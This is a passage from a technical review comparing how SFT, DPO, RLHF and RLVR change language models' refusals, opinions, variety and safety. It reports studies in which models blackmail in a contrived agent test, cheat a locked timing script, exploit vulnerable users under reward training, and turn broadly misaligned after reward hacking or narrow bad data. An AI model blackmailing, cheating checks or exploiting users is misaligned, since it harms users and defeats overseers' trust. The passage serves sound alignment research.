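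They state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof gives equality. The covariance measures whether successful answers tend to be safer or less safe than the rest. Suppose half of a model's answers succeed, 70% of those are safe, and all of the unsuccessful ones are safe, so 85% of all answers are safe. If training eliminates the unsuccessful answers, that share falls to 70%. If success and safety were unrelated, the share wouldn't change.

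Dividing answers into types isn't a restrictive assumption, since each complete answer could count as its own type. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, which real runs with early stopping don't. More importantly, Cho and colleagues justify treating success and safety as independent by assuming that the reward is zero outside the target task. Every answer to a harmful request would then get the same reward, so the optimal model would answer such requests just as the starting model does.

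That conclusion follows only if the prompts in the objective include harmful requests, so that the KL penalty discourages changes in the answers to them. The experiments trained only on maths or code prompts, so neither the reward nor the penalty applied to harmful requests. Answers to those requests could change only because the model uses the same weights for all prompts, and the theorem doesn't cover that effect. It does cover the maths prompts, but nearly every answer to them is safe, so the covariance is close to zero simply because safety barely varies.

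The same reasoning applies to SFT. If a model could change its answers to maths problems without affecting anything else, SFT on maths would leave its refusals unchanged. The theorem therefore can't explain why SFT weakened refusals more than RLVR did.

When success and safety are related, Cho and colleagues give a worst-case limit on the change in safety, equal to the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If a fraction p of the original answers were successful and training removes all the unsuccessful ones, this limit is √(1/p − 1). For a model that was successful 80% of the time, safety could change by up to 50 percentage points. For one that was successful half the time or less, the limit is at least 100 points, so any change is possible under it. The penalties in their own runs were so weak (β ≤ 0.001) that the optimal model would give almost no unsuccessful answers.

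### Comparisons on the same data

A better test would use the same prompts for both methods and report refusals separately. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts, but published the results of their two safety tests only as part of a five-task average. That average fell more after SFT, so SFT probably caused a greater loss of refusals, but the average doesn't show how much greater. The difference might also be smaller with the gentler SFT settings that Joshi and colleagues used.

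*Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with DPO and four other methods, keeping the data, LoRA setup and optimisation settings the same. The table gives the percentage of jailbreak prompts that succeeded against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over training runs of different lengths.

| Training data | SFT | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school maths | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 9.1 ± 1.3 |
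| Engineering questions | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 10.9 ± 1.7 |
| Legal reasoning | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.3 ± 1.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 12.4 ± 1.7 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |

Models trained with SFT and DPO were about equally vulnerable on every dataset, and both became more vulnerable as training continued. DPO did no better even though the rejected answers in its pairs included unsafe ones, whereas SFT received no information about safety. The DPO loss printed in Vennemeyer and colleagues' paper omits the comparison with the starting model, so their result may not carry over to standard DPO. A model could also become more vulnerable to jailbreak prompts while still refusing plain harmful requests, or the other way round.

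*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tests whether models whose refusals have been suppressed regain them after further training with either SFT or RLHF, the latter using a learned reward model. SFT on general instructions brought many of the refusals back, while RLHF left them suppressed. Roughly 0.1% of the SFT data consisted of refusals. The reward model also gave harmful answers low scores, but this signal was much sparser, and the paper doesn't formally compare the two methods. The result fits the idea that SFT changes a model's behaviour more, but here the larger change made the model safer. If RLHF generally changes refusals less, it would help preserve them in a model that already refuses well and do little for one that doesn't.

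## How supervised examples set broad traits of the finished model

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a short research update of June 2026, reports that most of the safety-related behaviour of Gemini models seems to be in place by the end of SFT, before reinforcement learning begins. This surprised the researchers. The finding is about the training that first turns a pretrained model into an assistant, whereas the experiments on lost refusals mostly retrained finished assistants.

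### Gemini with SFT alone

The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had finished only pretraining, trained them with SFT alone on Gemini's own data mixture, and compared them with the production models. One set of tests posed dilemmas in a single prompt, and a judge model recorded how often the model chose wrongly and how often it recognised that it was being tested. Another set measured how often the model gave harmful responses and how often it refused harmless requests. In a coding test, the model had to speed up an algorithm timed by a locked script, and a judge counted how often it cheated. The researchers also ran 50,000 anonymised user prompts through the models and had judges flag unwanted behaviours, though many of the flagged cases were probably false alarms.

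The SFT-only models scored much like the production models across these tests. The researchers warn against extending the claim to other model families and say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

The post attributes the result to pretraining and SFT together. Without scores for the pretrained models, nobody can tell how much each contributed. One commenter suggested that Gemini's safety-related reinforcement learning may have been weak, in which case the result would reflect one company's training more than reinforcement learning in general.

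### The advantage of coming first

The comparison shows the stage by which the traits have appeared, but because SFT came first, it doesn't show that the SFT loss changes a model more than a reward would. A pretrained model asked how to pick a lock might continue with instructions, a forum argument or more questions. Whichever stage first turns it into an assistant necessarily determines many of its behaviours, including whether it refuses and how it handles political questions.

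OLMo 3 allows a rough check because its developers released checkpoints from each stage, as well as models trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on two sets of harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of final answers that a judge model labelled unsafe.

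| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after SFT, DPO and RL | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, after SFT, DPO and RL | 7.6 | 15.3 |

SFT accounts for nearly all of the fall in both versions. The later stages changed the rates by at most 5 points, and raised them in three of the four cases. But reinforcement learning also had large effects when applied directly to the pretrained model. Training on instruction following cut the SORRY-Bench rate from 39.0% to 10.3%, while training on a more general set of tasks raised it to 55.7%. Both shifts are several times larger than any change from DPO or reinforcement learning after SFT. Pretrained models often stray from the question, so part of these shifts may reflect more coherent answers, and the released models differ in their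 data as well as their training method. Still, the figures suggest that much of SFT's apparent effect comes from being the first stage after pretraining.

SFT can also pass on behaviour that another model learned through reinforcement learning. Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to make one model refuse dangerous requests reliably, then uses that model's answers as SFT data for the next one. The new model would refuse reliably after SFT alone, so researchers comparing its training stages would attribute the behaviour to SFT, even though it originated in the first model's reinforcement learning.

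In other model families, later stages have sometimes changed broad traits more than they did in Gemini. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a model similar to o4-mini that went through SFT and then RLVR on maths, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training. During RLVR, its scores rose on every chat-based alignment test except one about blackmail. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* describes a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2 that emerged during DPO. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that quirks Tülu 3 picked up in SFT grew or shrank unpredictably during DPO and RLVR but generally did not disappear.

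The OpenAI experiment also tested traits acquired before SFT. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well and another on the same number about systems behaving badly. After SFT and RLVR, the two copies still differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but not consistently in chat or when acting as agents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the source of the documents, had found that such effects weaken but persist through later training. It therefore remains unsettled how much pretraining can determine a finished model's character.

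### Swapping the teacher's answers

In a follow-up, also from June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers looked for the part of the SFT data that gives Gemini its traits. They chose three traits that SFT-only Gemini has and some other models lack. The first is date confusion, in which the model doubts that it is really 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year. The second is blackmail, which occurs in a contrived test where the model, working as an agent, finds compromising information. The third is negative emotion, which appears when a user keeps telling the model it is wrong.

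The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data, changing only the teacher, the model that wrote the answers. The trained model showed date confusion and blackmail when the teacher was Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when it learned from the original OLMo answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. It also showed neither when the teacher was Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1, two other Chinese models. Negative emotion, by contrast, depended little on the teacher but fell when OLMo's prompts replaced Gemini's.

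Next, the researchers changed the answers only on selected prompts. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where the Gemini or the OLMo answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected the 540 where either answer involved roleplay. Using Gemini answers on those prompts and OLMo answers on the rest was enough to produce the trait. The reverse arrangement removed it. Deleting the selected prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect.

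Deleting the roleplay examples probably fails because the remaining 9,460 answers are all in Gemini's manner, and the student generalises from them when it roleplays. Swapping the answers instead gives the student 540 examples of a different manner on the prompts closest to the test, and SFT changes a model most where the model considers the supplied tokens unlikely.

Blackmail was also easier to transmit than date confusion. Using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts about harmful requests, less than 1% of the data, raised the blackmail rate. A low rate can partly reflect a model failing to notice the opportunity for blackmail. The student trained on OLMo answers noticed it slightly less often than the other students, but it was also the least likely to act on the opportunity when it noticed.

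*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced the blackmail result with open models from different families. The teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. Conmy used LoRA to fine-tune the student, a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that had already had chat training, on Gemma's answers to 20,000 OLMo prompts. About 4% of the prompts involved roleplay.

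| Student's training data | Blackmail rate, % |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.7 |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8 |
| Roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2 |
| Roleplay prompts answered by Qwen3.5 9B | 8.7 |

The transfer doesn't always happen. Conmy found almost no blackmail by a pretrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Gemma's answers, or by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which was probably too small to handle the scenario coherently.

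### Why deleting examples fails

The DeepMind researchers had drawn up a list of possible reasons why filtering fails. The teacher swaps count against several of them.

| Explanation | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and any SFT data would bring it out | Other teachers' answers removed date confusion and blackmail |
| Gemini's SFT prompts cause the trait, or leave the right behaviour unspecified | Date confusion and blackmail also appeared on OLMo's prompts, but negative emotion fell when the prompts changed |
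| Subliminal learning: unrelated data carry the trait between models with the same initial weights | Teacher and student had different initial weights |
| The student learns that it is Gemini, then acts as pretraining text describes Gemini | The three traits responded differently to the same changes |
| The student infers a whole character from the answers that remain | Not tested directly |
| Mild forms of the trait get past the filter | Not tested directly |

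Other experiments also count against subliminal learning. In the standard demonstration, a teacher model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats. Anthropic reports that this fails when teacher and student have different base models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile even when both start from the same model. A Qwen student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt (the instruction that opens a conversation) matched the one used in training. With no system prompt, the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

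Conmy tested the idea that the student adopts its teacher's identity. Removing every answer that mentioned Google or its models stopped a Qwen student from identifying itself as Gemma, but left its negative emotion unchanged. The teacher mattered in that experiment, since students of a Llama model showed much less negative emotion. This conflicts with DeepMind's result, perhaps because Conmy chose as the teacher a Gemma model whose answers were unusually despondent.

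Either of the last two explanations in the table could account for Conmy's results on political censorship. A Qwen teacher denied about 44% of documented facts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government. A small Llama student trained on its answers denied about 35%, up from 1% before training. Conmy had already removed the only 4 of the 20,000 training examples that a classifier flagged as related to China, but the teacher's other political answers may still have contained hints. Adding 660 prompts about China with honest answers from another model cut the student's rate to about 5%.

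SFT may also bring out a character that the model already has. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained OLMo 3 with LoRA on about 25,000 SFT examples. For each of seven behaviours, they ranked the examples by how much they appeared to contribute to it, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, this did no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples used "valid" with a word such as "feelings", but removing the top 10% didn't make the model tell users "your feelings are valid" less often. Training only on coding problems also produced most of the behaviours.

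Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo had learned these habits during mid-training, a late part of pretraining whose data already included chat examples. On that view, SFT makes the model act consistently as an assistant, and the habits appear as part of that role. Refusal was the exception, since filtering reduced it and training on coding problems didn't raise it at all. At least in OLMo, SFT seems to teach refusal through a limited set of identifiable examples.

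Filtering can fail for preference data as well. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), removing the 60,000 most suspect examples from a DPO dataset did not reduce sycophancy. Diffuse traits are therefore not unique to the SFT loss.

### Emergent misalignment

Filtering works much better when a trait comes from a distinct batch of bad data. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers to 18.7% of unrelated test questions. When they used a judge model's ranking to remove half the data, nearly all of it bad advice, the rate fell to zero.

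This spread from narrow bad data to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Betley and others discovered it in 2025, when they used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Harmless training can also make a model lose its refusals, but in emergent misalignment the training answers are themselves bad. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct harmful requests, so the harmful-response rate may not show the change.

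Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Good advice in the same fields had no such effect. Versions of GPT-4o with and without earlier safety training became misaligned to a similar degree. In datasets of fixed size, misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were bad for health advice, but only at 75% for code.

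Later replications report substantial rates of misaligned answers in smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice, over 168 prompts with eight answers each. These figures aren't directly comparable because the studies use different questions and judges.

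Wang and colleagues explain the spread with "personas", characters the model learned to imitate in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after SFT. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. The same bad adviser could have given all of the thousands of bad answers on one subject, so making that character more active lowers the loss on all of them at once, but it also changes the model's answers on every other subject.

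Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They also found that training on human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on synthetic instructions and answers based on the same content did. It seems to matter that the bad content appears as the assistant's own answer, as it does in SFT.

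The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment varies widely between test questions, and that the model's activations on a question before the narrow training partly predict how it will answer afterwards.

The change is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and gave it 35 steps of SFT on secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. A few examples can therefore shift a broad trait in either direction. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports that chat examples also gave Gemini 3 Flash good traits. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad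 advice, so SFT is not the only method that can change broad traits.

### Opinions traced through SFT and RLHF

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked one kind of trait, opinions on contested subjects, through both stages of training. They started from pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and applied SFT on either Alpaca or WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT. They then trained the resulting models with RLHF (PPO with a KL penalty), DPO or SimPO.

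The study measured the models' opinions by asking them 550 questions on 11 topics at many points during training. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The "value drift" in the paper's title is the change in these average probabilities, not a KL divergence.

SFT changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model became 38 points more neutral after training on WildChat, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca instead made it 15 points more supportive and hardly any more neutral. These shifts match the most common stance in each dataset. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral, many because ChatGPT had declined to take a side, and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

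Preference training on two standard datasets changed stances less than SFT did. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, but some of their figures are larger than that word suggests. Across the nine combinations of method and topic that they tabulate for the UltraFeedback dataset, the largest change in any stance ranged from 5 to 27 points. The 27-point change is larger than the 15-point shift from SFT on Alpaca.

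They suggest that the data limit the effect, since the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually express similar opinions and differ mainly in style. To test this, they had a model write supporting and opposing answers to 9,453 prompts, then trained on pairs in which the preferred answer always took the same side. The table shows how many percentage points the preferred stance gained in the Llama 3B models.

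| SFT data and preferred stance | Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat, support | Immigration | 0 | 53 | 15 |
| WildChat, support | Abortion | −1 | 84 | 43 |
| WildChat, oppose | Immigration | 8 | 46 | 2 |
| WildChat, oppose | Abortion | 1 | 90 | 0 |
| Alpaca, support | Immigration | 7 | 28 | 6 |
| Alpaca, support | Abortion | 11 | 41 | 14 |
| Alpaca, oppose | Immigration | 37 | 26 | −2 |
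| Alpaca, oppose | Abortion | 35 | 68 | 7 |

With these pairs, DPO could overturn the opinions that SFT had set. Its 90-point shift on abortion is more than twice the largest shift that Bhatia and colleagues highlight for SFT. SFT's influence therefore lasted in their main experiment in large part because the preference data barely changed the models' opinions.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values learned in SFT, and they credit the KL penalty. Their conclusion fits the models trained on WildChat but not the Alpaca results, where PPO increased opposition by 16 to 54 points across the 11 topics under the same penalty. (The paper prints identical shifts for a Qwen model, evidently a copying error, so it isn't certain which model the figures describe.) A likelier reason for the difference is that a model that almost always stays neutral produces few opposing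 answers for PPO to reward.

The methods are hard to rank because their learning rates differed. DPO used a rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times the rate for PPO and SimPO, which may explain much of DPO's larger effect. SFT used 2 × 10⁻⁵, forty times the PPO rate. A fair comparison would also need training data that express opinions equally strongly and the same starting model for both methods, since SFT always came first here.

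## When preference-based or reward-based training changes a model more

Reinforcement learning can change a model more than SFT. The model writes its own training answers, but the reward determines which of them become more likely, and the highest rewards can go to answers the model almost never gives. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and a reward model scores it one point higher than the safe answer. The optimal policy under the RLHF objective gives the harmful answer 0.7% of the time if the KL penalty weight β is 0.5, and 96% of the time if β is 0.1. On-policy training therefore keeps a model close to its starting point only if the reward isn't higher for harmful answers or answers unlike its usual ones, or if a strong penalty or early stopping limits the training.

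### Less variety in the answers

An early exception to the general pattern was in the variety of a model's answers. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT with RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The RLHF used PPO, started from the SFT model and had a KL penalty (β = 0.05). The main task was summarising Reddit posts, and Kirk and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained to follow instructions.

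RLHF generalised better than SFT on the hardest test, which used instructions with several linked steps. The RLHF model's answers beat the reference answers more often than the SFT model's did, with GPT-4 as the judge, and the RLHF model lost less of its advantage on unfamiliar instructions. The evidence from summaries is weaker. Both models' scores fell by similar amounts when the models moved from Reddit posts to news articles. In a check on 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time, but human labellers preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time.

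To measure variety, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and used three measures:

- **Wording:** the number of distinct short word sequences, adjusted for length.
- **Meaning:** one minus the average similarity between vectors that represent each summary's meaning.
- **Logic:** how often sentences from different summaries contradict rather than imply each other.

On the first two measures, the RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's. The paper shows the results as bar charts without printed values. The logic measure showed no meaningful difference. None of the measures showed a meaningful difference for the instruction-following models, perhaps because the measures suit short answers better. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike after RLHF.

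Variety can disappear because training on a learned reward tends to concentrate probability on the highest-scoring answer. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of ten summaries, and one scores half a point more than the others. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.05, the optimal tuned model gives that summary more than 99.9% of the probability. Almost all the variety has gone, even though KL(tuned || start) is only 2.3 nats and the model wrote every summary itself.

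When Kirk and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 1, higher penalties gave less varied summaries, and generally worse ones. In theory, a higher penalty should preserve variety, because the optimum approaches the SFT model as β grows. PPO was therefore probably failing to reach the optimum.

The RLHF model had also been through SFT, and the comparison included no pretrained model. It therefore shows that RLHF removed some of the variety left after SFT, but does not show whether RLHF removed more than SFT did. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures the change at both stages for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models, although their reinforcement learning was RLVR with no KL penalty, not RLHF. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks.

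| Training line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RLVR directly on the pretrained model | – | – | −7 | 93 |

SFT caused most of the loss of variety in the Think line, and RLVR alone caused little. The Instruct row is harder to interpret because its SFT started from a Think model that had already been through SFT. This second round used answers from more sources and raised variety from 38% to 62% of the original. DPO then removed 23 points, compared with 4 in the Think line, where little variety was left. The effect of each method therefore depended on the data and on how much variety earlier stages had removed.

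Reward-based training could still cause a large loss of variety on a single task. On grade-school maths, the RLVR stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety. The paper attributes this to probability concentrating on the most common correct strategy. Some loss is desirable, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer kinds of answer. When only correct answers were counted, 38% of the loss remained on one programming benchmark and 83% on an instruction-following benchmark.

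RLVR may also have preserved variety partly because it taught the model nothing about some tasks. In story writing, the models trained only with RLVR after pretraining kept nearly all the pretrained model's variety, but a judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's only about half the time. The finished Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the variety, and the judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time.

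### Abilities lost under RLHF

Researchers call the kind of loss that InstructGPT suffered on public benchmarks during PPO the alignment tax. OpenAI reduced it with a variant called PPO-ptx, which mixes pretraining text into reinforcement learning:

PPO-ptx objective = RLHF objective + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The coefficient γ sets the weight of the added pretraining term. When γ is zero, the method is plain PPO, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the pretraining term substantially reduces the alignment tax and leaves the main benefit of RLHF intact. Ouyang and colleagues report that both plain PPO and PPO-ptx, the version with the pretraining term, significantly outperformed GPT-3, and that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model to those of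 the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The KL penalty is computed only on the training prompts, so the pretraining term probably helps by covering other text. It is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, applied to text that the model didn't write, so OpenAI used off-policy imitation to protect the model's existing abilities during on-policy reinforcement learning. Off-policy data can do this if it contains examples of those abilities.

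These results show that RLHF can weaken some of a model's abilities, but not that it weakens them more than SFT does, because the PPO model was trained with both. *RLHF Deciphered* adds that RLHF models may lose calibration, the match between the probabilities a model gives and how often it is right.

### When DPO makes the preferred answer less likely

DPO's loss can fall while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as in the earlier four-answer example. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability moves to another good answer, but the probability can also move to an answer with the opposite meaning.

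They first produced the effect by training models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.96 to as low as 0.27, on average over ten runs. Most of the tokens that became notably more likely were variants of the same word, such as "yes". When they trained it to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

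The cause is how the network computes logits. Each logit is the inner product of a vector representing the text so far and a vector for the token. Suppose the token vectors have two coordinates, with "No" at (1.0, 0.2), "Never" at (1.3, −0.2) and "Yes" at (−1.0, 0.2). To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the text's vector along the difference between them, (−0.3, 0.4). Both words have a large positive first coordinate, which we can think of as their negative meaning. Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves a slightly negative first coordinate, so the text's vector moves away from that meaning.

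| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | −0.22 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Never | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Yes | +0.38 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The DPO loss has fallen because "No" is now 22 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but "Yes" is the only answer that has become more likely.

Preference training can also reduce refusals when it is meant to increase them. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench more often. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model being trained, used a judge to label them as refusals or not, and always preferred a refusal to a harmful answer. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, and another model chose the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma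 model and from 74.4% to 33.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing.

This is a more serious failure than losing refusals during maths training, because the only goal of this training was to increase refusals. SFT on the preferred refusals would have directly raised their probability, and adding an SFT term to the DPO loss prevented the fall.

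To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the network's final internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

score = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A high score means that the network represents the two answers similarly. On two general preference datasets, training on pairs with higher scores lowered the probability of the preferred answers more, while training on the pairs with the lowest scores raised it. On the safety data, the researchers adjusted the score for length and trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding the SFT term did. Pairs of two refusals tended to have high scores, as the explanation predicts, and so did pairs of two harmful answers. Training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate.

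Pairs of answers from the model being trained still damaged its refusals, whereas human-labelled pairs from various other models caused no displacement because one answer in each pair was clearly better than the other. RLHF keeps sampling new answers, so it would probably correct this kind of error if its reward model scored harmful answers poorly, but Razin and colleagues didn't test that. They also note that DPO often works well, so displacement must often be harmless.

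### Rewards that favour harmful answers

Fresh samples can't correct a wrong reward. A developer usually can't measure exactly what they want, so they reward something correlated with it, such as user satisfaction. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises the measured reward in ways the developer didn't intend.

Eshuijs and colleagues studied this in three settings, using 11 chat models (0.5 to 14 billion parameters) that they trained with GRPO on simulated user satisfaction. In the first, the model acted as a therapy chatbot and its notes described some users as easily persuaded. In the second, a general chatbot gave advice on risky choices and could recognise vulnerable users only by how they wrote. In the third, the model answered political questions from users who were either open-minded or wanted agreement. A separate judge scored how far each answer encouraged the risky behaviour or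 endorsed the user's politics. They measured exploitation as the peak difference during training between this score for vulnerable users and for the others.

| Setting | Rank correlation between model size and exploitation | Variation in reward explained by the harm score, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 | 5 |
| General advice | +0.81 | 29 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | 65 |

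Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when acting as therapists, but more in the other two settings. The political result is the least secure. When the researchers left out one model at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.12 to 0.56. Oddly, all these figures are below the full result of 0.72, so the two calculations may not have used the same data.

Changes to the advice setting suggest why the correlation reversed. Telling the model that it was a therapy chatbot was enough to remove the positive correlation with model size. When the researchers also described vulnerable users explicitly and removed the differences in writing style, the correlation came close to the one in the therapy setting. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they also seem better at detecting that a user wants approval.

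The last column of the table, which covers only answers to vulnerable users, suggests another possible reason. In the therapy setting, the reward for these answers was only weakly related to how harmful they were. Models could raise it by asking questions, for example. If harmful answers earned little extra reward there, training would have done little to teach a capable model to give them. But the therapy figure may be low partly because the models gave few very harmful answers in that setting, so it can't establish how strongly the reward favoured harm.

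The paper argues that on-policy training gives safety-trained models a buffer, because GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model samples. Each run sampled 3,000 answers, half of them for vulnerable users. A model that gave harmful encouragement 0.1% of the time would produce it only once or twice in those 1,500 answers unless training made it more common. The researchers tested part of this argument in the therapy setting by training two 7-billion-parameter pretrained models in the same way. Both learned to exploit vulnerable users strongly, while chat models of the same size learned to do it only slightly or not at all. Size can't explain the difference, but safety training may not be the only cause, because chat models have had other training too.

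The paper also claims that off-policy training bypasses this buffer, but this is an untested inference, because all the runs used GRPO and none used SFT or other off-policy training for comparison. The inference is plausible, since SFT raises the probability of every supplied token, however low it was before. But the buffer isn't dependable even in on-policy training. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed no exploitation at the start of therapy training. The 4-billion-parameter model still showed none halfway through, so a run half as long would have made it look safe, but it then changed sharply and ended up worse than the two smallest models.

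### Broad misalignment from reward hacking

The harm in those experiments matched what the reward favoured. Reward hacking can also lead to bad behaviour that the reward did not favour, much as SFT on narrow bad advice can cause emergent misalignment. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes from recent experiments that reward hacking generalises widely.

The most prominent of these experiments is in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and others (2025), which used reinforcement learning environments from the training of a commercial model. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, reward hacking in these environments caused misalignment in both safety tests and realistic tasks where the model worked as an agent. They add that the result is hard to reproduce because the model was closed and few training details are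 public.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) has since reproduced the effect in a simple open-source environment. The researchers ran reinforcement learning four or five times in each condition and measured misalignment at the end. Models that learned to hack the reward became more misaligned. Training in environments that resisted hacking reduced the misalignment, which suggests it comes from rewarding the hacks rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

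They could also reduce the misalignment without removing the opportunity to hack, by using inoculation prompting. In this method, the training prompt tells the model to misbehave, which makes the misbehaviour less likely to carry over to prompts without that instruction. It worked in the open-source environment, as it had for MacDiarmid and others. How a reward affects a model's broader character therefore depends partly on how the prompt presents the rewarded behaviour.

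Training on the model's own samples offers little protection against this kind of change. A coding model may cheat on only a few attempts, but if those attempts pass the tests and honest ones fail, every update makes cheating more likely. The theorem about policy gradients doesn't rule this out either, because if only cheating earns the reward, any model that always earns it must always cheat, including the one closest to the original.

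### Targets far from anything the model does

Even a correct reward can require a large change in the model. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts must move at least 13.8 nats from its starting distribution on the new task to become fully correct, whatever the training method.

In the two-hump simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning (reverse KL) began to cause forgetting when the spare curve started four to six units from the new hump instead of three. They conclude that reinforcement learning can cause forgetting when the new task is very far from what the model already does.

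One extra unit of distance makes samples near the new hump much rarer. The spare curve and the new hump both have a standard deviation of 0.7. When they are three units apart, about one sample in 2,000 from the spare curve falls within one standard deviation of the new hump's centre. At four units, about one in 800,000 does. The simulated objective still gives training a direction, because it scores every sample by its probability under the target. A pass-or-fail reward would give no direction until an attempt succeeded.

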